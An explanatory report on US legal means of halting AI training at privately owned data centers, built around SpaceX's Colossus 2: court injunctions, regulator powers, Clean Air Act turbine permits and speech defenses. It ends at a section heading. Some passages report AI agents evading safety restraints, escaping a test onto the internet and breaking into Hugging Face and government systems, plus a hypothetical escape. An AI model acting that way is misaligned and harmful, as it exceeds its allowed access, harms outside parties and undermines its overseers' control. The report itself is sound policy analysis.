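# Legal powers to halt AI work at privately owned data centers

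## What does a developer escape by owning its data center?

Companies that build advanced AI models need tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Most rent at least some of that computing from a cloud provider, a firm such as Amazon or Microsoft that runs data centers and sells access to the machines inside. Some also own data centers. A cloud provider can cut off a developer whose work is dangerous, but no provider can do that to a developer working in its own data center. If that developer refuses to stop, usually only a government can force it to, and the government needs a legal power that applies.

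### Clusters, training and serving

A cluster is a large group of linked AI chips, in one or more data centers, that developers use to train or run models. SpaceX, a rocket company that now also develops AI, similarly defines a cluster in its *S-1/A*, the prospectus it filed in June 2026 before selling shares to the public, as an integrated system that supplies the computing power for "training and running advanced AI models." The same cluster can do both, but a shutdown affects training differently from running models.

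To train a model, a developer starts with a network of numerical values, called weights, and adjusts them over weeks or months while the network processes enormous amounts of data. SpaceX expects its next models to have several trillion weights. Thousands of chips have to work in step the whole time, which is why developers like to train in one big cluster or a few close together. Engineers save copies of the weights along the way, known as checkpoints, so an interruption normally loses only the work done since the last copy. The trained model is a very large file, and the developer can keep copies of it anywhere it has storage.

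Serving, which engineers call inference, is the use of a finished model to answer requests. Each request occupies a small part of a cluster for a short time, so a company can spread the work over many sites, including rented ones. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began renting chips in Memphis from SpaceX in 2026, it meant to use them mainly to answer Claude subscribers, while SpaceX moved its own training to a newer site, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. A government can therefore often stop a training run at one site, but to stop a model in service it may have to reach every site where the company runs it, or else the company itself.

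### The private cutoff

A private cutoff happens when a cloud provider refuses, suspends or withdraws computing access under its contract, without going to court. Standard cloud terms usually let the provider suspend a customer that breaks the rules, fails to pay or creates a security risk. The provider can do this quickly because it controls the accounts and the machines. How much warning the customer gets depends on the contract and on how long the provider is willing to wait. In January 2021 Amazon's cloud division gave the social network Parler about a day's notice, over violent posts on the site, and then took it offline. Amazon needed no one's permission to do this, though Parler sued afterwards.

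A provider can cut off a customer quickly only if there is a breach of contract, or something the provider can plausibly treat as one. Large computing deals often run for years and lock both sides in for a while, so a provider that merely dislikes what a customer is building may have to wait to end the contract.

### Colossus 2, owner and landlord at once

The running example of an owner is Elon Musk's company xAI, which trains its Grok models on the Colossus 2 cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, and has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026. The local grid could not deliver enough electricity on the company's schedule, so it installed gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) reports that by July state regulators had counted 69 turbines and the plant's capacity had reached about 1,775 megawatts. The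 civil rights organization NAACP has sued over the turbines, and *Powering Data Centers and the Permitting Problem* (Coleman, 2026) explains that it wants a court to shut them down until they have air permits.

SpaceX uses the name Colossus II for data centers in both Memphis and Southaven, which form part of one cluster, so regulators in two states have some authority over it. The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* reports that by the end of November 2026 the company had connected to the grid of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power utility that the federal government owns. An order against only the turbines at the company's own power plant may now leave part of its computing running.

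SpaceX also rents out some of the cluster. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity across Colossus (the older Memphis site) and Colossus II. Grok 5 was in training at Colossus II at the time, according to an excerpt from SpaceX's prospectus that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted on his blog. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings and finds that by October the price had risen to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Anthropic expected in December. Google has reportedly made a deal with SpaceX as well (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*).

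SpaceX is therefore Anthropic's landlord at Colossus 2 and has no landlord itself. But SpaceX can't use the exit clause quickly. Neither side can cancel the two current agreements during their initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. After that, either company can leave on 90 days' notice, so the earliest exit by that route is around the beginning of April. SpaceX also told the US securities regulator that if the Anthropic agreements ended, it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers or its own models. SpaceX was making a point about revenue, but it also suggests that removing one developer from a cluster doesn't necessarily leave the chips idle.

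### What an owner still depends on

A developer that owns its data center has no provider that can refuse to host its work. Officials also lose a way to act indirectly, since a government that wants a tenant to stop can pressure the provider and may never have to confront the developer.

Other private parties keep some leverage over a developer that owns its data center. SpaceX claims "full ownership of training infrastructure" in its prospectus, but its risk disclosures show that it still depends on outsiders. It rents some of its AI computing from cloud providers and buys its chips from a small number of suppliers, with no long-term contracts. It also needs natural gas, water and telecommunications, and Apple or Google could remove its apps from their stores.

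Most of this leverage is partial or slow. If a chip supplier refuses the next order, the installed chips keep running. An app store can make Grok harder to reach but can't stop a training run. Losing the telecoms links would badly hurt the service, but training on data already on site could probably continue for some time. Gas is the exception because the cluster can't run without electricity, though SpaceX has a new grid connection to fall back on.

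A developer that owns its data center gives courts and regulators more to act on than one that rents. Both have officers and a bank account, but an owner also has a building, a power supply and chips in its own name. SpaceX's Colossus 2 stands at a known address, needs permits for its buildings and, in the NAACP's view, for its turbines, and contains chips worth billions of dollars that nobody can move overnight. A court can also summon, fine and, as a last resort, jail SpaceX's officers. The company as a whole held almost $16 billion in cash at the end of March 2026, before it raised another $75 billion from its share sale, so it could pay a substantial fine, but the fine would have to be large for the company to notice.

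### Four different halts

People who call for a "halt" to AI work can mean any of four acts, and a legal power that achieves one may not help at all with the others.

If officials order a company to end a training run, its engineers can stop the job, leave the chips on, and have the cluster free for other work an hour later. The last checkpoint survives, so the company can resume the run as soon as the order lapses, or earlier at another site if the order covers only this one. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company has complied, because a cluster draws a great deal of power whether it is training a model or serving one to users. Enforcing the order therefore requires inspectors, or records that the company cannot easily falsify.

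Withdrawing a model from use is a different act, and a US developer has already had to do it. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *The Law of Stop* (Perez 2026) recounts that Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic restored access in stages, ending on July 1. No official went to a data center. The order was addressed to the company, and as far as anyone can tell, it would have worked the same way if Anthropic had owned every chip it used.

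Powering down a building is the least targeted of the four, because it stops everything running there, for every tenant. At Colossus 2, it would stop Grok's training and whatever part of Anthropic's Claude service runs on the rented chips, so a government acting against one developer would also disrupt its competitor. The effect lasts only as long as the power stays off. The model weights survive on disk, and any copy elsewhere remains usable.

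Seizing the hardware stops work for the longest time, because the developer then has to find other chips, which are scarce. The government also has to decide what to do with the working cluster it has taken. But even seizure does not eliminate a model if the developer has stored the weights elsewhere.

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, raises a related difficulty with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own across many computers. Stopping an agent's activity in one place may leave it running somewhere else. The problem is milder for a training run in a single building, but it is about as bad as he suggests for a model like Claude, which runs in several companies' data centers and would keep running if Colossus 2 were switched off.

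### Who can compel a stop

In practice, requests come before orders. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed releasing its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. It complied under protest, and the government's leverage came from voluntary agreements. Another company could have refused, and one that owns its data center might find that easier because it has no cloud provider to worry about. A compulsory stop needs an order, which in the United States can come from three places.

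A court can order a developer to halt AI work, but only if a federal department, a state attorney general, or a private party with a legally recognized claim brings a case. The halt usually takes the form of an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, and the judge enforces it with contempt penalties. Whoever sues has to show that the company is breaking the law or is about to. Running a dangerous training job does not by itself violate any federal statute.

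An agency can issue an order under a statute without going to court first. The statute sets what the agency may order and what it must find beforehand, and the owner can ask a court to suspend or cancel the order. The government at least presented its June directive to Anthropic as an order of this type. According to Perez, the Commerce Department never published the directive or stated its legal basis, which made it harder for outsiders to judge whether it was lawful.

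The president can also order a stop, but while he directs federal officials, he can command a private company only where a statute or the Constitution gives him the power. The Supreme Court enforced that limit in 1952 when it ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. In early June 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14,409, on advanced AI. The order does not name anyone who may order a deployment halted, and its section on frontier models, the most capable ones, states that it does not authorize any requirement that developers get a license or approval before building a new model.

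In a real dispute the three would probably overlap. A president might invoke a statute and an agency write the order, and if the company refused, the agency would end up in court. An owner willing to fight can usually get a judge involved at some point, but the cluster may or may not keep running while the judge decides.

### Why the United States comes first

According to Perez, Congress has not passed a law on stopping AI systems, and state AI laws require companies to report, assess or disclose but do not let anyone order a shutdown. The June episode is consistent with this, since the government used export controls when it wanted a model withdrawn. Anyone trying to stop Colossus 2 today would likewise have to use a law that Congress wrote to address something else, such as air pollution, electricity supply, war production or foreign threats.

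Other governments have written somewhat more explicit rules. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a stop button or something similar. But Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. The United States is home to SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and it is where officials and private litigants have tried borrowed powers against leading AI developers, so it is the place to see how such powers work in practice.

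A borrowed power's usefulness depends on what it lets the government order, who has to act, how fast it works, and what the owner can argue in reply. Speed matters more than it may seem, because SpaceX brought the first part of Colossus II online in 91 days, while the industry benchmark for a much smaller data center on an empty site is roughly two years. A lawsuit filed when the work began could easily have still been at its opening motions when the chips were switched on.

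## Can a court order a privately owned cluster to stop?

A federal court can order a company to stop training an AI model, even if the company owns the data center. The hard part for the government is bringing a case that a judge can act on, which requires a cause of action (a claim the law allows it to bring), a defendant within the court's jurisdiction, and sworn evidence.

Finding a defendant is easy when the developer owns its cluster. SpaceX runs data centers in Memphis and Southaven, so it can be sued in the courts there over what it does at them. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had a harder argument for jurisdiction when he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) bases the Florida court's authority on ChatGPT's millions of users in the state. That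 may well be enough for claims about how OpenAI sells ChatGPT to Floridians, but it is a weaker basis for an order about training, which OpenAI does elsewhere.

### What the judge has to find

A plaintiff who wants a halt before trial asks for a preliminary injunction. The Supreme Court set the modern test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008, via Justia), a dispute over Navy sonar. The plaintiff must be likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, and the balance of hardships and the public interest must both favor granting it. Harm is irreparable if money could not make up for it later. Perez notes that a mere possibility of such harm is not enough.

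The requirement that irreparable harm be likely suits AI risk badly. Suppose credible experts tell the judge that a training run has a 5 percent chance of producing a model that causes a disaster. Most people would want the run stopped, but 5 percent is not "likely" in the ordinary sense. The government could try to describe the harm instead as the risk that the public already bears while the run continues. Some appeals courts also let a strong showing on one part of the test make up for a weaker one on another, but the plaintiff still has to show that irreparable harm is likely.

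The sonar case does help the government somewhat. The Court sided with the Navy against environmental groups, relying heavily on senior officers' sworn declarations that the training was essential. A judge would probably treat a sworn warning from national-security officials with similar respect. But a developer with military customers could file declarations of its own.

A temporary restraining order is faster to get than a preliminary injunction. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies* reprints, lets a judge issue one without notifying the other side. To get one this way, the government must file a sworn statement of specific facts showing that irreparable injury will occur before the company can be heard. Its lawyer must also certify any efforts to give notice and explain why the court should not require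 it. The order lasts at most 14 days, though the judge can extend it by the same period for good cause. The company can ask the judge to dissolve it on two days' notice. A preliminary injunction can last until the end of the trial, but it always requires notice.

Either order binds the company, its officers, employees and lawyers, and anyone actively working with them, as soon as they actually know of it. An engineer who receives a copy by email and keeps the run going risks being punished personally, even if his manager tells him to continue.

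Plaintiffs normally have to post security, a sum that covers the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Rule 65 exempts the United States but not a state or a neighborhood group. If an order powered down Colossus 2 for 14 days, Anthropic's rent alone for that period would be about $1.4 billion at the full-delivery price. Judges have discretion over the amount of security and often set it low in public-interest cases, but SpaceX would certainly bring up the lost rent.

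### Which law does a training run break?

The hardest case for the government is a developer that has all its permits and has not hacked or lied to anyone, but is training a model that officials believe will be dangerous.

Public nuisance is the most flexible claim. It covers unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares, such as safe air or a passable road, and it needs no specific statute. Courts can also stop a nuisance that has not happened yet if the threat is strong enough. Florida's suit asks the court to find that marketing and distributing ChatGPT in the state is itself a nuisance, according to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Judges have disagreed about whether the doctrine extends to products. Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, ruling that nuisance law did not reach that far, while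 a federal judge in San Francisco held the pharmacy chain Walgreens liable for an opioid nuisance a year later. An unreleased model is a harder case than either because it has not yet affected the public.

The federal government has a famous precedent for suing without a statute that authorizes the suit. In 1894 it obtained an injunction against the leaders of a national rail strike, and the Supreme Court upheld it the next year in *In re Debs*. But the strike was blocking trains and mail, and later courts have been wary of the precedent.

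State attorneys general have a stronger legal basis, because consumer-protection statutes expressly let them ask for injunctions. Kentucky wants a permanent injunction against the chatbot company Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Florida's request goes much further. On September 28, 2026, Attorney General Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

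The September motion asks for more than the claims in Florida's June complaint support. The complaint alleges deceptive practices and public nuisance under state law and asks the court to stop those practices in Florida, but the motion would halt development work in other states. If a company calls an unsafe product safe, the natural remedy is an order to stop saying so or to stop selling it. A judge would need some further reason to stop the company from building its next product.

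Uthmeier's evidence is stronger than his legal theory. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the motion draws on OpenAI's own accounts of models that bypassed safety restraints, and cites attempted hacks of US government websites and an intrusion into an Australian health department site. Uthmeier argues that OpenAI has in effect admitted it can't regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). However, Walker and Lotz add that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm, which weakens his case because he has to show irreparable injury.

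OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models by the time Florida filed. A company that has just stopped can argue there is nothing left to enjoin, although courts distrust defendants who stop under pressure and remain free to restart. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the pause ended on October 1, three days after the motion.

Florida's case has moved slowly. OpenAI took the June suit to federal court, arguing that it relied on a federal children's privacy law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida asked the federal judge to send it back and called the move an attempt at delay, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). The September motion went to the state court in Highlands County, WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks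 halt to OpenAI development* (2026) reports, so the case had evidently returned. By then almost four months had passed since the complaint. No ruling on the motion had been reported by early December.

The federal government's fastest claims come from statutes on computer crime and fraud. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of hacking, including government bodies, sue for an injunction. Another statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1345, lets the attorney general ask a court to stop ongoing or imminent mail or wire fraud. In March 2020 the Justice Department used it against a website offering fake coronavirus vaccine kits and got a restraining order the same weekend. In 2011 the department relied partly on the same statute against Coreflood, a network of infected computers, and the court let it send those machines a command that shut down the malicious program.

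Neither statute covers training as such, because a run that stays inside its building doesn't enter anyone else's computers. The government has a much stronger case if the system breaks out. Perez recounts that in July 2026 some 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal test of hacking ability found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI needed four days to trace it to its own agents, so during that time nobody could have named the right defendant. OpenAI could also have argued that the Act requires intent and that no person intended this break-in. That argument gets weaker with each escape, because a company that keeps running a system it knows has broken out has reason to expect it to happen again.

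Regulators can sometimes order a company to delete a finished model because of the data used to train it. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, ordered the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models that it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. Perez thinks this kind of order is the most promising for AI, because the danger lies in the weights. But he notes that the agency relies on the company's sworn statement that it has deleted them. Such an order would not help against a developer whose data was lawful.

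The All Writs Act, which dates from 1789, lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction. It can't by itself authorize a court to stop a cluster, because the Supreme Court has held that it creates no new jurisdiction, but a court can use it once a proper case exists. In 1977 the Supreme Court let a judge use it to make a telephone company help with a surveillance order. In 2016 one magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, and another refused a similar request. The government dropped the first case after finding another way to unlock the phone. In an AI case, a judge who had already enjoined a training run might use the Act to make a utility or a data-center contractor help carry out the order.

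### Regulators that need a judge and regulators that don't

Some regulators can stop dangerous activity without any of this. Perez surveys their powers, and they vary more than one might expect.

| Regulator | Does it need a court first? | How it stops something |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Yes | An inspector who finds an imminent danger can warn the employer and workers and recommend action, but only a district court can order a halt, on the labor secretary's petition |
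| Environmental Protection Agency | Usually | It can issue its own emergency order, for up to 60 days, where a lawsuit is impracticable |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | No | It suspended the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | No | It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX at once, days after a second crash and before any finding of cause |

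The FAA and the California department can stop an activity by withdrawing permission they gave, such as the certification of an airline's aircraft or Cruise's driving permit. OSHA doesn't license ordinary workplaces, and its inspectors have to ask a judge to stop work. AI developers need no license to train a model. If Congress wanted an official to be able to halt a training run in an afternoon, following the aviation approach would mean requiring permission beforehand, which is a much bigger step than adding an emergency power. OSHA's power would be little use here anyway, since it protects the people working in the building.

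The FAA lifted its grounding order once it had specified the software changes and other corrections that each aircraft needed before flying again. A court order halting a training run would need similar conditions for restarting, or the parties would have to return to the judge to argue about what counts as safe.

Courts can also block a regulator's halt. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling, and a federal judge blocked it because the department had treated every rig as being as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the moratorium and issued another with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but the appeals court reversed that ruling because the injunction covered only the first moratorium. An order halting "all frontier training" would be open to a similar objection,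 that it treats every training run as equally dangerous. But if the order named only one run, the developer could start another under a different name.

In Perez's study of 1,213 reported AI harms, the system was stopped in 241 cases, 58 times by an agency and 41 times by a court. The cases mostly concern systems already in use, such as the facial-recognition cameras in the São Paulo metro that a Brazilian court halted in 2022. They are poor evidence about training runs, but they show that judges will stop an AI system when they have a law to apply.

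### Starting at 9 a.m.

Suppose an employee of a developer near Memphis calls the Justice Department. The company is training a model in its own data center, and agents from the run have twice escaped onto the internet and entered outside computers, including a federal agency's. Her managers know and intend to continue training.

The lawyers first need a legal claim. Because the agency was hacked, they can sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. If the employee had reported only that the model was becoming alarmingly good at designing pathogens, they would have no comparable statute ready and might not find one that day.

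Next they need three good declarations, signed under penalty of perjury. The employee has to sign one, and she may lose her nerve when she learns that the company will read it. Someone at the agency has to swear to the intrusion. An outside expert has to explain why cutting the run's internet access would not be enough, because the company will offer to do that, and judges usually prefer a narrower order if it would prevent the harm. Getting all three by 1 p.m. would be fast.

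Meanwhile, other lawyers draft the complaint, the motion, a legal memorandum and the proposed order. Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026), an emergency request against OpenAI in a California court, is an example of such a filing. It asked for a restraining order, a hearing on an injunction and early access to evidence, and came with a legal memorandum and the plaintiff's declaration. The proposed order against the Memphis developer has to describe the forbidden acts in detail without referring to other documents. It should tell the company to end the named run and any continuation of it, keep the checkpoints and logs, and let an inspector confirm that it has done so. The lawyers should also ask that the weights not be moved.

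Lawyers seeking the order must decide whether to warn the company. Judges are more comfortable when the company has been given notice, but notice also gives it time to copy the model weights elsewhere. If the lawyers proceed without notice, they have to certify why secrecy is necessary, and they will want evidence that this company would misuse a warning.

If everything goes right, a court could stop a training run on the day the government learns of it. For example, government lawyers might file at 4 p.m., go before a judge at 5, and have a signed order by 6:30. They would then email it to the company and its site manager, and agents would take a copy to the site. The engineers can end the run within minutes.

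If the government's request for a restraining order fails, the most likely reason is that the judge wants to hear the other side first. In July 2026 a federal judge in an unrelated case refused a restraining order for that reason and treated the request as an ordinary motion for a preliminary injunction, according to a filing published by the ACLU (2026). In the Memphis case, this could mean a week or two of briefing while the run continues, and a run near its end might finish before the judge rules. The company's lawyers would also bring their own experts and might discredit the government's hastily chosen one in cross-examination.

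Even a signed order is temporary. On Thursday the company can ask the judge to dissolve it. Within 14 days, or 28 with an extension, the government must be ready to meet the full four-part test with far better evidence than it can gather in a day.

### Contempt and emergency appeals

A company that ignores the order faces contempt, and the judge can fine it for each day until it obeys. A fine of $1 million a day would cost SpaceX about 1 percent of the rent Anthropic is due to pay it. The judge can also jail executives who refuse to comply, a penalty the company cannot take on for them. The union leader Eugene Debs served six months for defying the rail-strike injunction.

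The court can also act on the cluster itself. If a party fails to perform a specific act that a judgment requires, Rule 70 lets the judge appoint someone else to do it at that party's expense. An order to shut down named machines fits that rule better than an order to "refrain from training." A court-appointed engineer would still need passwords and cooperation from the staff, or would have to cut the power.

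Developers could also follow an order's wording while defeating its purpose. In the dispute between the game maker Epic and Apple, an injunction required Apple to allow links to outside payment pages. Apple allowed them but charged a commission on the purchases and showed users a warning screen. The trial judge held Apple in contempt, and an appeals court upheld that finding but narrowed the remedy. Perez notes that the Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to decide whether a company can be in contempt for violating the spirit of an injunction that does not explicitly prohibit its conduct. A ruling for Apple would make vague AI orders nearly useless, because a developer could end a "training run" and continue the same computing under the name "evaluation."

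The company can also appeal. Appeals courts don't normally review restraining orders, which expire quickly, but they can review a preliminary injunction at once. A company facing a costly restraining order can ask them to treat it as an injunction. It would also ask for a stay, which suspends the order during the appeal. Judges sometimes grant a short stay within hours to give themselves time to read the papers. After that, either side can go to the Supreme Court. The company has to obey the order in the meantime unless a court grants a stay.

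A developer halted by mistake loses time and money but can resume the run from its last checkpoint, whereas mistakenly staying the halt order could let the run finish and the weights spread, which no later ruling would undo. The government's lawyers would surely press this point, and it may be their best argument on the balance of hardships.

### Is training a model a form of speech?

A developer would probably argue that the First Amendment protects its model. xAI has already made this argument against Colorado, saying the state's AI law would force it to change how it trains Grok and so limit its freedom of speech. The Justice Department moved to join the case against the state, and in April 2026 a magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the law until the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The order did not decide whether training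 is speech.

The First Amendment argument against a shutdown order has real support. The federal appeals court that covers Tennessee held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that computer source code is protected expression. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech before it happens. Users could also claim a right to receive what a model writes.

The government would reply that it is stopping a dangerous process, regardless of what the model might say. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that code is speech but still upheld an order against a website that published a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. In Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a woman whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University makes a related argument, that the First Amendment does not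 protect OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI wants the shooting suits dismissed. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports its position that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information.

The free-speech defense looks stronger against an order withdrawing a model than against one stopping a training run, because an order objecting to a deployed model's answers would be about content, while a run in progress has no audience yet. The defense is harder to judge when officials fear a model because of what it could explain, such as how to build a weapon. In 1979 a federal judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, and the government dropped the case months later after similar material appeared elsewhere. But the government could rely on the Atomic Energy Act,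 which lets it seek injunctions against the release of nuclear secrets, and no equivalent statute exists for AI models.

A First Amendment defense is weakest when the government's complaint has nothing to do with AI. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that New York could close a bookshop because customers used it for prostitution, and that selling books did not bring the closure under the First Amendment. If a judge shut down the Southaven turbines over their missing air permits, as the NAACP has asked, SpaceX would have trouble arguing that the order was aimed at Grok's speech.

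## Can environmental law shut down a cluster's own turbines?

AI developers need no license to train a model, but they usually need a permit to burn gas on the scale that training requires. The Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, gives officials and neighbors a way to shut down a power plant that lacks this permit, without having to prove anything about AI. The NAACP has been trying since February 2026 to shut down the company's turbines at Colossus 2 this way. The federal government has stronger powers under the same law, but it has sided with the company.

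### Permits before construction

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the amount of certain pollutants in outdoor air, including fine particles and nitrogen oxides, gases that help form smog. Each state writes a plan for staying within the limits. Once the EPA approves the plan, federal officials and private plaintiffs can enforce it in federal court.

A major source of pollution needs a permit before construction starts. DeSoto County, which includes Southaven, officially meets the federal air quality limits. In such a county, a turbine plant counts as major if it could emit at least 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. The NAACP estimates in its complaint that the first 27 turbines at Southaven could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, about seven times the threshold.

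To get the permit, the company must model the plant's effect on local air and give the public a chance to comment. It must also accept emission limits based on the "best available control technology," meaning the largest reduction that regulators think is achievable after weighing cost and energy use. Mississippi also requires a construction permit for smaller sources, unless its rules exempt them. Large emitters of toxic pollutants such as formaldehyde need another approval.

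MZX Tech, the xAI subsidiary that owns the Southaven site, applied in August 2025 for a permit covering a set of permanent turbines and received it on March 11, 2026, according to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The wait was more than twice the 91 days SpaceX needed to bring the first part of Colossus II online. A developer building at that speed has a reason to start with turbines it can describe as exempt from permitting.

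### What the EPA can do by itself

If a plant violates a state plan, section 113 of the Clean Air Act lets the EPA order it to comply, impose a fine, or sue for penalties and an injunction. The agency must first notify the company and the state, then wait 30 days. The company can ask a court to review an order, probably without waiting for the EPA to enforce it. The Supreme Court allowed this in 2012 for similar orders under the Clean Water Act.

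Section 167 is more direct, because it lets the EPA issue an order or go to court to prevent the construction of a major plant that doesn't meet the permit rules. In the leading case, the operator of a zinc mine in Alaska wanted to add its own generator, and state regulators approved a cheaper pollution control than the EPA thought the law required. The EPA ordered the company not to build, and in 2004 the Supreme Court upheld the order by five votes to four. Approval from Mississippi would therefore not necessarily protect a developer from such an order.

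An owner whose turbines are already running has a better argument, because in 2013 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that the federal permit rules for major plants apply to building a plant, not to operating it afterwards. The EPA therefore could not use those rules against the later owners of an old coal plant. The argument is weaker at Southaven, because Mississippi's rules require a permit to operate as well as to build, and because xAI has kept adding turbines.

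The EPA's fastest tool is section 303, which covers pollution that presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to public health, welfare or the environment. The agency normally has to ask a court to stop the pollution. If a lawsuit would be too slow to protect people, it can issue its own order, which takes effect at once. It must first consult state and local authorities and try to confirm its information. The order lasts up to 60 days. If the agency sues within that time, the order continues for another 14 days, or longer if the court allows.

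Officials have rarely used this power, and the results have been mixed. During a severe smog in Birmingham, Alabama, in November 1971, the EPA asked a federal judge to make about two dozen companies cut production, and the judge ordered the cuts within hours. In May 2021 the EPA itself ordered an oil refinery in the US Virgin Islands to halt after it had spattered nearby homes with oil. In 2023 the government sued a synthetic-rubber plant in Louisiana under the same section, but a new administration dropped the case two years later, before any court had decided whether there was an emergency.

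Section 303 of the Clean Air Act would be the natural choice for a government that wanted to shut down Colossus 2 the same day. It covers moving sources of pollution as well as fixed ones, so the company couldn't avoid an order by calling its turbines mobile. However, the government would need evidence of dangerous air pollution, and a fear that Grok 5 might help someone build a weapon wouldn't count. SpaceX would also point out that the turbines had run for more than a year without the EPA objecting.

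SpaceX could also argue that pollution was a pretext. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association pursue a claim that a New York regulator had used her power over insurers to punish the group's speech. SpaceX would make a similar claim if officials had publicly complained about Grok's answers before pursuing the turbines' nitrogen oxide emissions. That claim would be much harder to win if the permit violation were real and the EPA treated other plants the same way.

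### When is a turbine "mobile"?

The Southaven dispute depends on whether a gas turbine on a trailer counts as a stationary source of pollution, as a building would, or as movable equipment. The Clean Air Act requires construction permits for stationary sources. For vehicles and "nonroad engines," which include bulldozers and many portable generators, the EPA mostly regulates the manufacturer, and the person who parks one at a site doesn't need a construction permit for it. Under the EPA's definition, a portable engine stops being nonroad if it stays in one place for more than 12 months.

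xAI relied on a state version of this idea. On July 25, 2025, an xAI vice president told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about the company's plans for temporary turbines at Southaven. Four days later the department replied in a two-paragraph letter that they needed no permit. It called them "mobile" because each would stay attached to something like a flatbed trailer, and "temporary" because each would remain for less than 12 months. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) gives the state's rule in similar terms: mobile generators need no air permit if they operate for less than a year.

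The company's best defense is that Mississippi's air permit regulator told it by letter, before it installed the turbines, that it could go ahead. Even a judge who thinks the regulator was wrong might hesitate to impose heavy penalties on a company that asked first.

The NAACP argues that the trailers don't matter. Federal emission standards for large gas turbines apply to "stationary" turbines, which the EPA defines to include any turbine that doesn't propel itself while it works. A turbine mounted on a vehicle for portability can still be stationary. The turbines at Southaven generate electricity where they stand. Each is more than 100 feet long and weighs 200,000 pounds, according to the NAACP's figures in Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026). The Act's definition of a nonroad engine also excludes engines that fall under the standards for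 stationary sources, so the turbines can't be nonroad engines if those standards cover them.

In January 2026 the EPA revised its emission standards for stationary gas turbines. *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*, a press release from Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, says the agency confirmed that turbines like xAI's need permits. This is a reading by a party's lawyers, but the rule does seem to help their case. It sets separate emission limits for temporary turbines, which the EPA would hardly need in a rule about stationary turbines if temporary turbines counted as mobile. Earthjustice's page about the case, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, includes thermal drone footage of the Southaven turbines running almost two weeks after the rule.

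The company's position has also weakened over time. The first 18 turbines were on the site by the end of August 2025, so any that never left had been there for 12 months by the end of August 2026. The permanent plant meant to replace them isn't due until early 2027. xAI would have to argue that the state's exemption starts again when one turbine is swapped for another, but the EPA's definition of a nonroad engine specifically prevents such a restart.

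### The NAACP sues

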